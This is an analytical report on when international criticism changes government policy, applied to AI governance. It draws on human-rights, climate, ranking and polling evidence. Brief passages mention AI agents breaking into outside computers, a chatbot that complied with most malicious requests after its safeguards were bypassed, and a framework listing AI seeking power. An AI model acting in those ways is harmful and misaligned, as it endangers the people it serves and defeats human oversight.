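Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, compare three ways a government can reply when accused of breaking international law: denying the facts, attacking the law or the institution behind it, and pleading special circumstances. In their experiments, denials and special circumstances both made Americans less willing to punish the accused country. Attacks on the law had no significant effect. Foreign policy professionals around the world, recruited through LinkedIn, responded much as the American public did.

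A rebuttal from an international organisation completely cancelled the effect of a government's denial, but only partly cancelled the effect of a claim that special circumstances excused its actions. Inspectors can more easily establish whether soldiers killed prisoners than whether an emergency excused the killings.

In an earlier paper, *Strategies of Contestation*, Morse and Pratt divide a government's image among its own citizens into morality, performance, lawfulness and allegiance. A government's reply to criticism can protect one of these even when it can't protect another. For instance, calling foreign critics enemies doesn't show that the government obeyed the law, but it may convince citizens that the government is on their side.

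Governments also try to influence what people abroad are willing to say about them. In *Making the World Safe for Dictatorship* (2021), Alexander Dukalskis distinguishes promoting a good image from obstructing a bad one, and collects more than 1,000 reported cases of authoritarian states threatening or attacking their exiled critics. He and Alexander Cooley argue in *Dictating the Agenda* (2025) that these states now use the companies, universities, media and sports through which liberal ideas once spread. In October 2019, a manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team posted a message supporting protesters in Hong Kong, and China's state broadcaster took the league's games off the air for a year. The league estimated its losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which showed other companies how much a single post might cost them.

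Finally, an accused government can defeat criticism in a vote. Human Rights Watch's *China's Influence on the Global Human Rights System* (2020) accuses Beijing of avoiding scrutiny at home and helping other governments escape it in international bodies. In August 2022, the UN human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, might amount to crimes against humanity. That October, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the report. Indonesia and Pakistan voted with China.

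The report remained public, so China had not stopped anyone from hearing the criticism. But defeating a resolution may still protect a government's funding, because the studies of World Bank loans and foreign investment found stronger reactions to UN votes than to the abuse itself.

### What governments cannot control

Governments cannot always keep their secrets. In November 2019 the *New York Times* published parts of 403 pages of internal documents on the Xinjiang detention camps, leaked by someone inside the Chinese political establishment. Exile and foreign-funded media spread such material in local languages, but they can lose their funding. Radio Free Asia, whose Uyghur journalists were among the first to report on the camps, depended on American government money and suspended its news operations in October 2025 when that money stopped.

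Many well-placed Chinese people read foreign news despite the government's internet controls. Only about 5 per cent of the people Gruffydd-Jones interviewed in China admitted to learning of foreign criticism by getting round these controls, but officials, academics and executives have more reason than most to do so. People who read foreign criticism don't necessarily agree with it. Of 31 Chinese students and university staff he interviewed in the United States, 22 disapproved of American presidents meeting the Dalai Lama, and several said living abroad had made them more patriotic.

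Domestic censorship cannot block penalties that other countries impose, such as trade restrictions. Since June 2022, American law has presumed that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour, and customs officers can turn them away unless the importer proves otherwise.

This may help to explain why *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (2012) finds autocracies more sensitive to international shaming than democracies. It attributes the difference to autocracies' lack of opposition parties and a free press to reveal abuses, so foreign criticism provides more new information. This explanation holds only if the criticism gets past the censors or affects the government from outside. ChinaFile's *China's Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices* identifies another weak point. The Communist Party implicitly claims that China does not need free elections because its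 people are happy with the Party's rule, and evidence of repression contradicts that claim.

Elected governments use many of the same replies, but they find it harder to silence people at home who disagree. When the US government was accused of torturing terrorism suspects, it argued that the usual rules did not cover the suspects, which Morse and Pratt would class as a plea of special circumstances. In January 2023 India's government dismissed a BBC documentary about Prime Minister Narendra Modi as propaganda with a colonial mindset, and used emergency powers to make YouTube and Twitter remove clips of it. Students then organised public screenings, and opposition politicians shared links.

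### How Chinese media treat criticism over AI

Gruffydd-Jones counted the foreign criticisms of China's human rights record that Chinese newspapers reported, but nobody appears to have done the same for criticisms of its AI policy. Official statements offer some evidence of which AI criticisms get reported, because state media generally follow them.

Those statements treat the dangers of AI as real and shared. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that listed AI systems seeking power and trying to take control from humans among future risks. But when foreigners act against Chinese AI, officials often describe it as an attempt to contain China. In early 2025 several governments barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from official devices, citing data security. China's foreign ministry denied that the Chinese government makes companies collect data illegally,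 and accused the other governments of applying the idea of national security too broadly and politicising technology.

Both messages can appear in one speech. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for agreement on how to balance AI development with safety, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. So Chinese readers can learn that AI is dangerous without being told that foreigners think China handles it badly.

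Gruffydd-Jones's findings suggest that the Chinese press would be most likely to report general American complaints about Chinese AI, especially during a dispute over chips, and least likely to report detailed test results from a neutral laboratory. It is harder to predict how the press would treat test results from the United States. In September 2025 the US government's AI institute reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. An editor could present the report as proof of American hostility, but readers might then notice the figures.

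If such a report did reach the Chinese public, most people would probably judge it the way the interviewees judged criticism of ivory. Surveys generally find them optimistic about AI, and they can't see a badly tested model the way they can see smog, so their reaction would depend heavily on whether they considered the critic a friend. A serious accident in a Chinese city could change that.

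## Which channel works on which kind of government?

International criticism can hurt most governments with some audiences but not others. A government that keeps a foreign report out of its newspapers protects itself from its voters' reaction, but not from the reaction of its lenders or the foreign counterparts its officials meet.

| Audience | What it must learn | What it can withhold | How fast the cost arrives | Governments most exposed |
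|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | That the government broke a promise or rule they care about | Votes | At the next election | Elected ones facing a free press and close contests |
| Activists with foreign allies | Evidence that foreigners will believe | Aid, arms and recognition, through their allies | Usually after years | Ones that silence critics at home but depend on other states |
| Donors, lenders and investors | That the country is isolated, risky or embarrassing | Aid, loans and investment | Often within a year | Ones that need foreign money and have few powerful friends |
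| Fellow officials | How the country's rules compare with their own | Respect and informal help | At the next meeting, though policy may take years to change | Ones whose specialists meet often and control the policy |
| Other states | That the state stands almost alone, or broke its word unexpectedly | Status, and trust in later agreements | At the next vote, summit or negotiation | Ones that want to join or lead a group, or to make many agreements |

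Leaders who will soon leave office can ignore a penalty that takes effect slowly. Wealth can protect a government from criticism, and so can being useful to its critics, as it did for Ben Ali's Tunisia. Rich states without competitive elections are the hardest to influence, although the United Arab Emirates tightened its money-laundering controls while it was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list.

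Some governments also get far more scrutiny than others. *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges* notes that climate monitors concentrate on the biggest emitters, and that campaign groups shame democracies more often than other states. It therefore predicts that big emitters will care more about both status and credibility, and that democracies will put credibility first. A small dictatorship may escape criticism because nobody checks its figures.

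### What climate experts expect

Astrid Dannenberg, Marcel Lumkowsky, Emily Carlton and David Victor asked more than 800 diplomatic and scientific experts registered for the UN climate conferences whether naming and shaming can enforce the Paris Agreement. The agreement requires governments to report their goals and progress, and according to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77 per cent of the experts agreed with using those reports to compare countries' efforts. Only 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to substantially affect their own country's climate policy, so at least a fifth supported the comparisons without expecting a substantial effect at home.

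The optimists were more likely to come from democracies with good political institutions, strong public concern about the climate, and ambitious, credible pledges. Europe fits that description best. The researchers expect a smaller effect in the United States, and probably the smallest in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China.

Shaming may therefore work best where it is needed least. The researchers reply that even keen governments slip. When Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, governments there could have gone back to coal for good, and the researchers think international visibility and political pressure at home plausibly helped to keep emissions in line with their goals. (High prices also made Europeans use less energy, which would have cut emissions whoever was watching.)

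Suppose, with invented numbers, that criticism leads a keen government to keep 95 per cent of its pledge instead of 85, and a reluctant one to keep 22 per cent instead of 20. Shaming could then be worth doing and still leave most of the problem in place. In climate policy, the keen government's extra 10 points are a real gain, because every tonne of carbon dioxide counts. They would be worth less against a danger that one careless state could cause alone, such as the release of an AI model that helps people to make a pathogen.

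The survey can't show that any of this happens. The 57 per cent is a share of experts, not the size of an effect, and nobody compared the experts' answers with what their governments did later. People who have spent decades in climate negotiations may want to believe that the process works. The experts know their own countries well, but one from a well-run country may be optimistic about every policy there. The pattern would also appear if governments with credible pledges were going to keep them anyway.

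An earlier survey led by Victor points to that last problem. UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed* reports that experts rated Europe's climate goals the most ambitious and credible, and APSIA's *Stories from Our Community* reports that they ranked the United States and Brazil last for credibility. If experts already trust European governments to meet their goals, their belief that shaming works on those governments may partly reflect that trust.

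Gupta and van Deursen (2025) are less hopeful. In *Making transparent the accountability deficit in the global climate regime*, they write that people may not use climate reports to hold governments to account, even when the reports reveal politically important facts. This is compatible with the survey if the experts were thinking of countries where newspapers and opposition parties do use such facts.

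The Paris experiments on American voters partly support the experts' view, while the cross-country study that found autocracies more sensitive to shaming is evidence against it. Neither is conclusive, because they did not measure the same kind of criticism, on the same subject, across both kinds of government.

### One ranking, several audiences

*Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) describes three ways a bad grade in a ranking can change a government's policy. Voters and campaign groups may demand improvement, officials may feel that the grade reflects on them personally, and investors or other governments may treat it as a warning. Numbers help because a journalist can scan them in seconds, while the reports behind them might take weeks to read.

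Their test uses the US trafficking report, the one that demoted Israel. Since 2004, the report has also had a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. They used data from 2000 to 2011 to record when each country criminalised every form of human trafficking. In any given year, a country in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to do so as a comparable country outside it. If a country outside the report had a 3 per cent chance each year, one in the report would have about an 11 per cent chance. Over five years, the chances would be about 14 and 44 per cent respectively.

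| Grade | Yearly likelihood of passing the law, compared with a country outside the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The jump between Tier 2 and the watch list suggests that governments care most about falling below a visible line. Even Tier 1 countries acted more often than unlisted ones, perhaps to keep their good grade. A country's first fall to the watch list or below made no clear difference to the likelihood of a new law in the following year, but had doubled it by the third year.

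American money does not seem to explain this. The grades can affect access to US aid, but waivers have made sanctions rare, and inclusion in the report was associated with new laws even in countries that received no aid. Voters may not explain much of it either, since a lower grade did not persuade Israelis to support more spending on the problem. Officials' pride is plausibly part of the explanation. When the United States raised Pakistan's grade, the interior ministry credited its minister and said the upgrade had improved the country's international standing.

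Kelley and Simmons say their statistics cannot prove cause and effect. The United States might have criticised countries that were about to act anyway, and it seems to have put Jordan on the watch list to hurry along a law already in progress. Kelley and Simmons found no general pattern of this kind. Countries with poor grades tended to have more corruption and weaker rule of law, which should have made new laws less likely. The results also held when they left out European Union members. But passing a law is easier than enforcing it, so the results are weak evidence of how many people traffickers still exploit.

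Repressive governments were slower to pass these laws. For each step down a seven-point scale of civil liberties, a country was about a fifth less likely to act, so a country three steps down was about half as likely. But this does not show that shaming fails on such governments. With the sevenfold increase for Tier 3, a repressive country would still be much more likely to act than a freer one outside the report. To find out whether bad grades affect repressive governments less, researchers would have to estimate their effect separately for each kind of regime.

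### The race to be good for business

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how quickly and cheaply companies could deal with official rules. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) looked separately for the index's effect on officials, investors and voters.

By 2015 more than 50 states had committees that used the index to plan reforms. These states made 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and rose 11 places while the others fell 13. They also gained about one place for each reform, nearly twice as much as other states, which suggests that they chose reforms that would improve their ranking.

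Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same four economic facts about an unnamed country. Some also read that it ranked 30th, others that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank. Those who read that it ranked 130th were about one point less willing, on a seven-point scale, to recommend investing than those who saw no rank, though this gap looked smaller and less certain after adjusting for the investors' backgrounds. Reading that it ranked 30th made no clear difference.

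In another experiment with Indian participants, the researchers told everyone that India ranked 130th for ease of doing business, but varied what they said about China's rank. When China ranked high, Indians cared more about improving their own country's rank. Narendra Modi had already campaigned on India's poor rank before becoming prime minister in 2014. He later promised to reach the top 30 and set up a similar ranking of India's own states. When India rose 30 places, he used the result against the opposition. His rival Rahul Gandhi told him to ask Indians whether doing business had become any easier.

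A study that Doshi and colleagues cite compared the index with surveys of firms and found that the formal rules it measured had little to do with what companies experienced. The evidence that publishing the ranks caused reform is also modest. After the first full ranking in 2006, two of four measures of starting a business improved beyond the existing trend, and both results were small and borderline. The World Bank had already published ratings for several years, which makes a sudden change hard to detect.

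Governments that care about a rank can also pressure whoever calculates it. The World Bank abandoned its Doing Business index in September 2021, after investigators found that the bank's leaders had pressured staff to improve China's score.

Most rankings have less influence than these two. AidData, a research group, surveyed nearly 6,750 policymakers and practitioners in 126 low- and middle-income countries about outside assessments of those countries, according to R4D's *Governance Data*. It found that some assessments were far more influential than others, that familiar ones had an advantage, and that assessments mattered most when governments were deciding which problems to work on. A new ranking may therefore take years to become well known enough to worry any minister.

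### When channels help or hinder each other

Criticism through one channel can strengthen criticism through another. A UN vote against a government gives World Bank members a justification for cutting its loans. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used one of the Doing Business measures when choosing which countries to fund, so a government with a poor score could lose aid as well as investors' goodwill. In both cases, the lender or donor can use a judgement that another institution has already published instead of investigating the government itself.

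Public grades can also give officials something to discuss in private. Kelley calls this scorecard diplomacy. *The role of external actors in shaping migrant health insurance in Thailand* describes it as more than naming and shaming, because the grading country also starts a dialogue and offers help to improve the grade. American embassies collect information for the trafficking report from ministries, police and local groups, and those contacts remain useful after the grades come out.

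But public criticism can ruin quiet diplomacy. After Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria, the American representative at the UN Security Council said she was "disgusted", and Britain accused both countries of failing in their responsibility. *The purpose of United Nations Security Council practice* doubts that this was wise. If the council offered the only way to protect Syrians, it made little sense to alienate two members with vetoes. Russia might have protected the Syrian government even without the public criticism. Western governments may also have been speaking to audiences at home, to show that the failure was not theirs.

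An invented example shows when it pays to go public. Suppose quiet talks have a 40 per cent chance of changing a policy, and public criticism would have a 25 per cent chance on its own. Going public reduces the chance that the talks succeed to q. If the two work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

chance of success = 1 − 0.75 × (1 − q)

This is better than 40 per cent only if q stays above 20 per cent. If criticism offends officials and cuts the talks' chance of success to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 33 per cent. If the talks keep a 30 per cent chance, the overall chance rises to about 48 per cent.

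Officials' expectations affect how much offence they take, since participants in peer reviews reported more pressure where they accepted it as part of the process. A regular report on every country is also harder to resent than a speech about one. Threats of material penalties may do more damage. Victor and his colleagues asked experts about linking trade to climate performance. Those from rich countries with strong institutions were the most likely to find it legitimate and useful, while others saw more risk to cooperation.

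Critics can limit the damage by dividing the work. The climate experts overwhelmingly wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to name and shame governments. Carlton says these bodies exist to help countries cooperate and do not condemn them, and that campaign groups and the media do so more effectively. A neutral body could publish the comparison and leave the condemnation to campaign groups and the media, so that its staff would still be welcome in the ministries that had done badly.

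## Do voters care enough about frontier AI for foreign criticism to matter?

Suppose a neutral body reported that a government had tested only a few of the AI models it had promised to test, and campaign groups condemned the government. Most voters might agree and still choose a candidate by the price of groceries. The damage would depend on salience, which is how much weight people give an issue when they judge a government, as distinct from their opinion on it.

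A minority that cares a great deal can outweigh a majority that cares a little. Imagine that 80 per cent of voters want compulsory safety tests for AI models, but only 3 in 100 of them would switch parties over it. Another 10 per cent oppose the tests, and 30 in 100 of those would switch, because their jobs or investments depend on AI. The government then loses:

- by refusing to require tests: 80% × 0.03 = 2.4% of voters
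- by requiring them: 10% × 0.30 = 3% of voters

In this invented case, the government loses more votes by doing what eight in ten people want than by ignoring them. It also can't lose votes it doesn't have, so if the people who care most about AI already support the opposition, their anger does the government little harm unless more of them turn out to vote because of it.

### How pollsters measure salience

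Pollsters can ask an open question, which people answer in their own words. Gallup, an American polling company, regularly asks Americans to name the "most important problem facing this country today". In February 2026, 29 per cent named the government or poor leadership and 20 per cent immigration, according to Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*. An open question shows what is on people's minds, but someone who worries about AI every week may still answer "inflation".

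Pollsters can also ask people to choose the most important issue from a list, which reminds them that AI is a possible answer, or ask about each issue separately. Pew Research Center (2026) used the second method in a survey published on 8 October. Of American registered voters, 44 per cent called AI "very important" to their vote in the midterm congressional elections. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84 per cent.

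Respondents in such a survey can call any number of issues very important. Adding up Pew's percentages shows that the average voter did so for about eight of the 16 issues, so the 44 per cent includes many people who would never base their vote on AI.

Poll results from autumn 2026 depend heavily on the question asked. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll that asked for a single issue. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports a similar question from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collects several polls that asked about issues separately. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives results from its exit poll.

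| Pollster | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC News | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3% |
| Gallup | Building data centres is extremely important to their vote | 30% |
| AP-NORC | AI is among the most important issues in their vote | 35% |
| Pew Research Center | AI is very important to their vote | 44% |
| CBS News exit poll | AI data centres were a major factor in their vote | Over 50% |

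Some of these questions were about AI and others about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run it. Even so, the share is clearly tiny when people have to choose one issue and large when they don't. The low figures are probably a better guide to how many people would switch parties over AI alone, while the high ones include people for whom AI might tip a close decision.

Opinion on AI is much less divided than its low rank suggests. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent of Americans said the Trump administration did not take the risks of AI seriously enough, and 62 per cent said AI could get out of control. The second figure was about the same as in August 2025, although AI agents had since broken into outside organisations' computers.

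Many of the voters most concerned about AI already supported Democrats, so the Republican administration had fewer votes to lose over the issue. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of people who supported Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 per cent of those who supported Republicans.

### Did AI affect the midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Political groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, although one network, Leading the Future, had launched with about $100 million. Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows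 tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

The results of local ballot measures were even more one-sided. By Mills's count, the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed development, and rejected 13 that would have helped it. (Reason counts two defeats for the opponents instead of one.)

These results are compatible with Cygnal's 1 per cent. People voting on a ballot measure decide only about data centres, so the vote of someone who cares only slightly about them counts as much as anyone's. In a race for Congress, the same person has to weigh data centres against everything else the candidates stand for. Foreign criticism of a country's AI policy might therefore matter more in a referendum than in an ordinary election.

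It is much harder to show that AI changed who won seats. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults. Among those who opposed a data centre in their community, 48 per cent intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Part of that gap arises because a larger share of Democrats (76 per cent) than Republicans (52 per cent) opposed data centres.

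The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the causation could run the other way. President Trump loudly supported data centres, so people who had turned against him for other reasons may have turned against data centres too.

Voters had many other reasons for voting as they did. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump and reports that most voters said his tariffs had hurt the economy and military action against Iran was wrong. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters chose the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

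Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, according to Reason. It attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, so that the issue no longer set the parties apart. But Democrats in difficult races may have been more willing to try a new subject, in which case the advertisements did not cause the poor results.

The campaign group Climate Power publicised a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). The figure measures which party voters preferred on the issue, so it can't show how many voted for a party because of it.

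Data centres probably added a little to a defeat that had larger causes. They may have affected politicians more than voters. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on several Democratic campaigns, noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He thought they had noticed public resistance, though he had not seen their private polls. A government that fears voters may come to care about an issue can change its policy before anyone votes on it.

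### Data centres, jobs and catastrophe

Foreign governments are more likely to complain that the United States lets companies release dangerous models than to complain about the noise from a data centre in Ohio. The midterms are therefore useful evidence only if voters were angry about the release of dangerous models as well as about data centres.

In the August survey, people explained their views of data centres in their own words. The environment came up in 28 per cent of answers, quality of life in 15 per cent and utility bills in 10 per cent. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the AI industry, and one of these respondents wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". Some of this group were probably thinking of surveillance or false information rather than a catastrophe.

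Jobs are a more widespread worry. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and only 5 per cent expect it to increase them. Mamo met young union members in Michigan who worried about careers they had only just started. But foreign critics have little to say about this either, unless a government has broken a promise to protect workers.

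When pollsters ask, Americans also say they want protection from the most serious risks. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Asked to choose between no regulation and mandatory standards to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, 78 per cent chose standards and 8 per cent chose no regulation. Overall, 86 per cent of respondents supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, as did 83 per cent of Republicans.

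Advocates choose which questions to ask, and this survey shows how much that choice can affect the result. Support for banning a local data centre was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38 per cent when the alternative came with safeguards. A group that wanted to report majority support for a ban could have published only the first result. An off switch also sounds as if it has no downside, and people tend to agree with statements that don't mention one.

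The general finding does not depend on advocates, though. EconoTimes reports that in a September Quinnipiac University poll, 91 per cent of adults considered AI guardrails important, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

None of these figures measures how important the issue is to voters. If only about 1 per cent of voters say AI drove their vote, and some of them were thinking of jobs or electricity bills, very few can have voted out of concern about catastrophic risk.

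Voters could come to care about frontier AI quickly. Data centres were hardly a political issue in 2025. They became one when companies proposed to build them near people's homes, and in 2026 they were on ballots across the country. The risks of frontier AI are harder to see, and voters may give them little attention until there is a serious accident.

### Seven countries, nine pairs of proposals

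Opinion outside the United States is broadly similar, but differs most in China. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented options whose features vary at random, and researchers estimate from those choices how much each feature matters.

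Respondents made nine choices between pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

If the aim made no difference, people would have chosen safety proposals half the time. They chose them about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, which means roughly 56 per cent of the time against 44. But in about 43 per cent of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. In the remaining 57 per cent, the gap must have been about:

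12 ÷ 0.57 = 21 points

Respondents therefore preferred safety to innovation by roughly 60 to 40 when the two were in direct competition. This preference is clear but much weaker than the 78 to 8 that the AI Policy Institute found when the alternative was no regulation. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong as the preference for safety over innovation.

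| Country | Safety or innovation? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany | Safety, strongly | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |
| Brazil, South Africa | Safety, less strongly | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | International |
| China | Safety, but not statistically significant | National |

The two leading AI powers are the only countries in the study whose citizens did not favour international rules. Foreign critics may therefore get less support from citizens of either country by accusing their government of ignoring an international standard than by saying it has put them in danger.

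Lundgren and Tallberg argue that the American approach, which favours innovation, companies and national freedom of action, is the least consistent with what citizens want, even among Americans. If Americans chose candidates based on this gap, their government would have a strong reason to close it. The experiment can't show whether they would, because participants chose only between AI rules, not between an AI rule and, say, lower taxes.

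### China, Britain and the European Union

Chinese people are more enthusiastic about AI than Americans or Europeans, but they still want the state to regulate it. In a 30-country survey by the polling company Ipsos, which the *AI Index Report* describes, people in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half in either country said the products made them nervous. In China, 78 per cent expected AI to save them time, compared with 56 per cent worldwide. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, China was among the three countries with the strongest support for regulating AI.

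These attitudes do not amount to a demand for restraint. The Chinese government already regulates AI and publicly acknowledges its dangers, so people can say that AI needs rules without criticising anyone. Online surveys in emerging economies tend to reach younger, urban and better-educated people. Chinese citizens can't vote their national leaders out, so how much they care about AI would affect the government mainly through public satisfaction and the risk of protest.

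British opinion is more wary. In a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. A YouGov poll commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025 found that 87 per cent of British adults would support a law making developers prove that their systems are safe before release, and that 60 per cent would outlaw AI smarter than humans. British politicians have still delayed the binding rules promised in a manifesto, which suggests they don't expect the issue to decide many people's votes.

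In the Eurobarometer, the EU's official opinion survey, 84 per cent of respondents said that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and transparency. The EU already has an AI law, so its governments have less reason to fear criticism on this subject, but they could lose support if others showed that they were not enforcing it.

### Whose criticism would people believe?

Voters have to believe critics before those critics can make an issue matter to them. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China on whom people trust in AI governance. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between.

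However, only 31 per cent of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country that Ipsos surveyed and well below the average of 54 per cent. They seem to have little trust in it, though more than they have in the alternatives. They could therefore still be receptive to criticism from a foreign critic other than China.

The EU may be the best placed to criticise a state's AI conduct. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. An international panel might do well too. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 Americans who should oversee increasingly powerful AI. Respondents had rated American dominance in AI as very important, yet they preferred multinational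 and public-private partnerships to their own government.

This seems to conflict with the conjoint experiment, in which Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. But the questions differed, and people may trust an international group to inspect powerful systems without wanting it to write the rules. If so, Americans might accept a finding from an international inspector more readily than a complaint that their country had broken an international rule.

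### Testing the missing link

The Paris experiments offer a rough way to guess how many votes foreign criticism of AI policy could move. If AI criticism worked as well as climate criticism did there, and one voter in five heard it, approval of a half-kept promise would fall by about 4.4 points. The cost in votes then depends on how many of those disappointed people would vote on AI:

| Measure of salience | Share who would vote on AI | Votes lost |
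|---|---|---|
| AI drove their vote (Cygnal) | 1% | 0.04% |
| Data centres are the most important issue (NBC News) | 3% | 0.13% |
| AI is very important to their vote (Pew) | 44% | 1.9% |

The first two figures would hardly ever change an election result. The last could decide many close elections, but it is almost certainly too high, because the same voters rated about seven other issues very important. The calculation also assumes that people would react to foreign criticism over AI as Americans did over the climate, which none of the polls and experiments above tested.

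Researchers could test it by adapting the Paris design. They would tell all participants that their government had promised independent tests of every frontier model before release, but had carried out only a third of them. One group would read no criticism. The others would read that a critic, randomly chosen from scientists at home, the EU, or a rival power, had said the government should be ashamed of breaking its promise. Researchers would also randomly vary the danger, so that some people read that an untested model could help someone make a pathogen and others that it could put people out of work.

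The experiment would need seven groups, one for each combination of the three critics and two dangers and one that reads no criticism. To keep the margin of error on a comparison between two groups to about 4 points, each group would need around 1,200 people, or 8,400 in each country. A sample that size is expensive, but it could detect an effect much smaller than the 22 points in the Paris experiment.

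Asking whether people approve of the government's record on AI would measure only their opinion. To measure salience, the researchers could borrow the conjoint method and have all respondents choose between pairs of candidates who differ on grocery prices, healthcare, immigration and the testing of AI models. If a poor record on testing lost candidates more support among respondents who had read the criticism than among the others, the criticism would have increased the weight those readers gave to AI. If the readers' approval fell but their choice of candidate stayed the same, the critics would have persuaded them without losing the government any votes.

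The choice of candidates would be most informative in a survey two weeks later that did not mention the criticism again. Researchers in China would need a different final step, such as asking how satisfied people were with the government or whether they wanted an independent inquiry. Before assigning an article, they could also ask respondents which one they would rather read, as Gruffydd-Jones did.

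## Could AI researchers, technology firms and foreign customers penalise a state?

Most voters give frontier AI little weight at elections, but the people who build, sell and buy the most capable systems deal with them every working day. These people may also be harder for a government to do without. A regime that tortures prisoners can use ordinary policemen and replace any who refuse, whereas a state that wants a leading AI industry needs a small number of unusually skilled researchers, chipmaking equipment from abroad, a few companies that can spend billions of dollars on computers, and customers who help pay for it.

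Need, the last of the four conditions for a cost, is therefore easier to meet here than in human rights. The others are more doubtful. These groups may care only about what their own employer or supplier does, and someone else may replace whatever they withhold:

loss to the state = value of the work or goods withheld × share that nobody replaces

Suppose 100 researchers resign from an American company over a military contract. Eighty join American rivals, ten leave the field and ten emigrate. The company has lost 100 researchers, but the country has lost only 20. If a rival takes over the contract, the armed forces may lose nothing. (These figures are invented.)

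### Where AI researchers train and work

MacroPolo, an American research group, tracked researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these researchers, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. Among those at American institutions, slightly more had first degrees from China than from the United States.

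The United States therefore depends on researchers who could go home, though few of the established ones have. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, after six years of worsening relations between the two countries.

According to Stanford's AI Index, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Some may have stayed away because they dislike American policy, but visa rules and better jobs elsewhere could also explain much of the fall, without anyone meaning to punish the country. In September 2025, for example, the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers abroad.

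A 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two top AI conferences asked what affects their decisions to migrate. Professional opportunities came first, followed by lifestyle and culture, and then the political climate. Politics matters to these researchers, but "political climate" covers far more than a government's AI policy. In a 2025 poll by the journal *Nature*, about three-quarters of more than 1,600 scientists in the United States said they were considering leaving because of the Trump administration's disruption of science. The respondents were self-selected and came from all fields, and those considering leaving may not leave.

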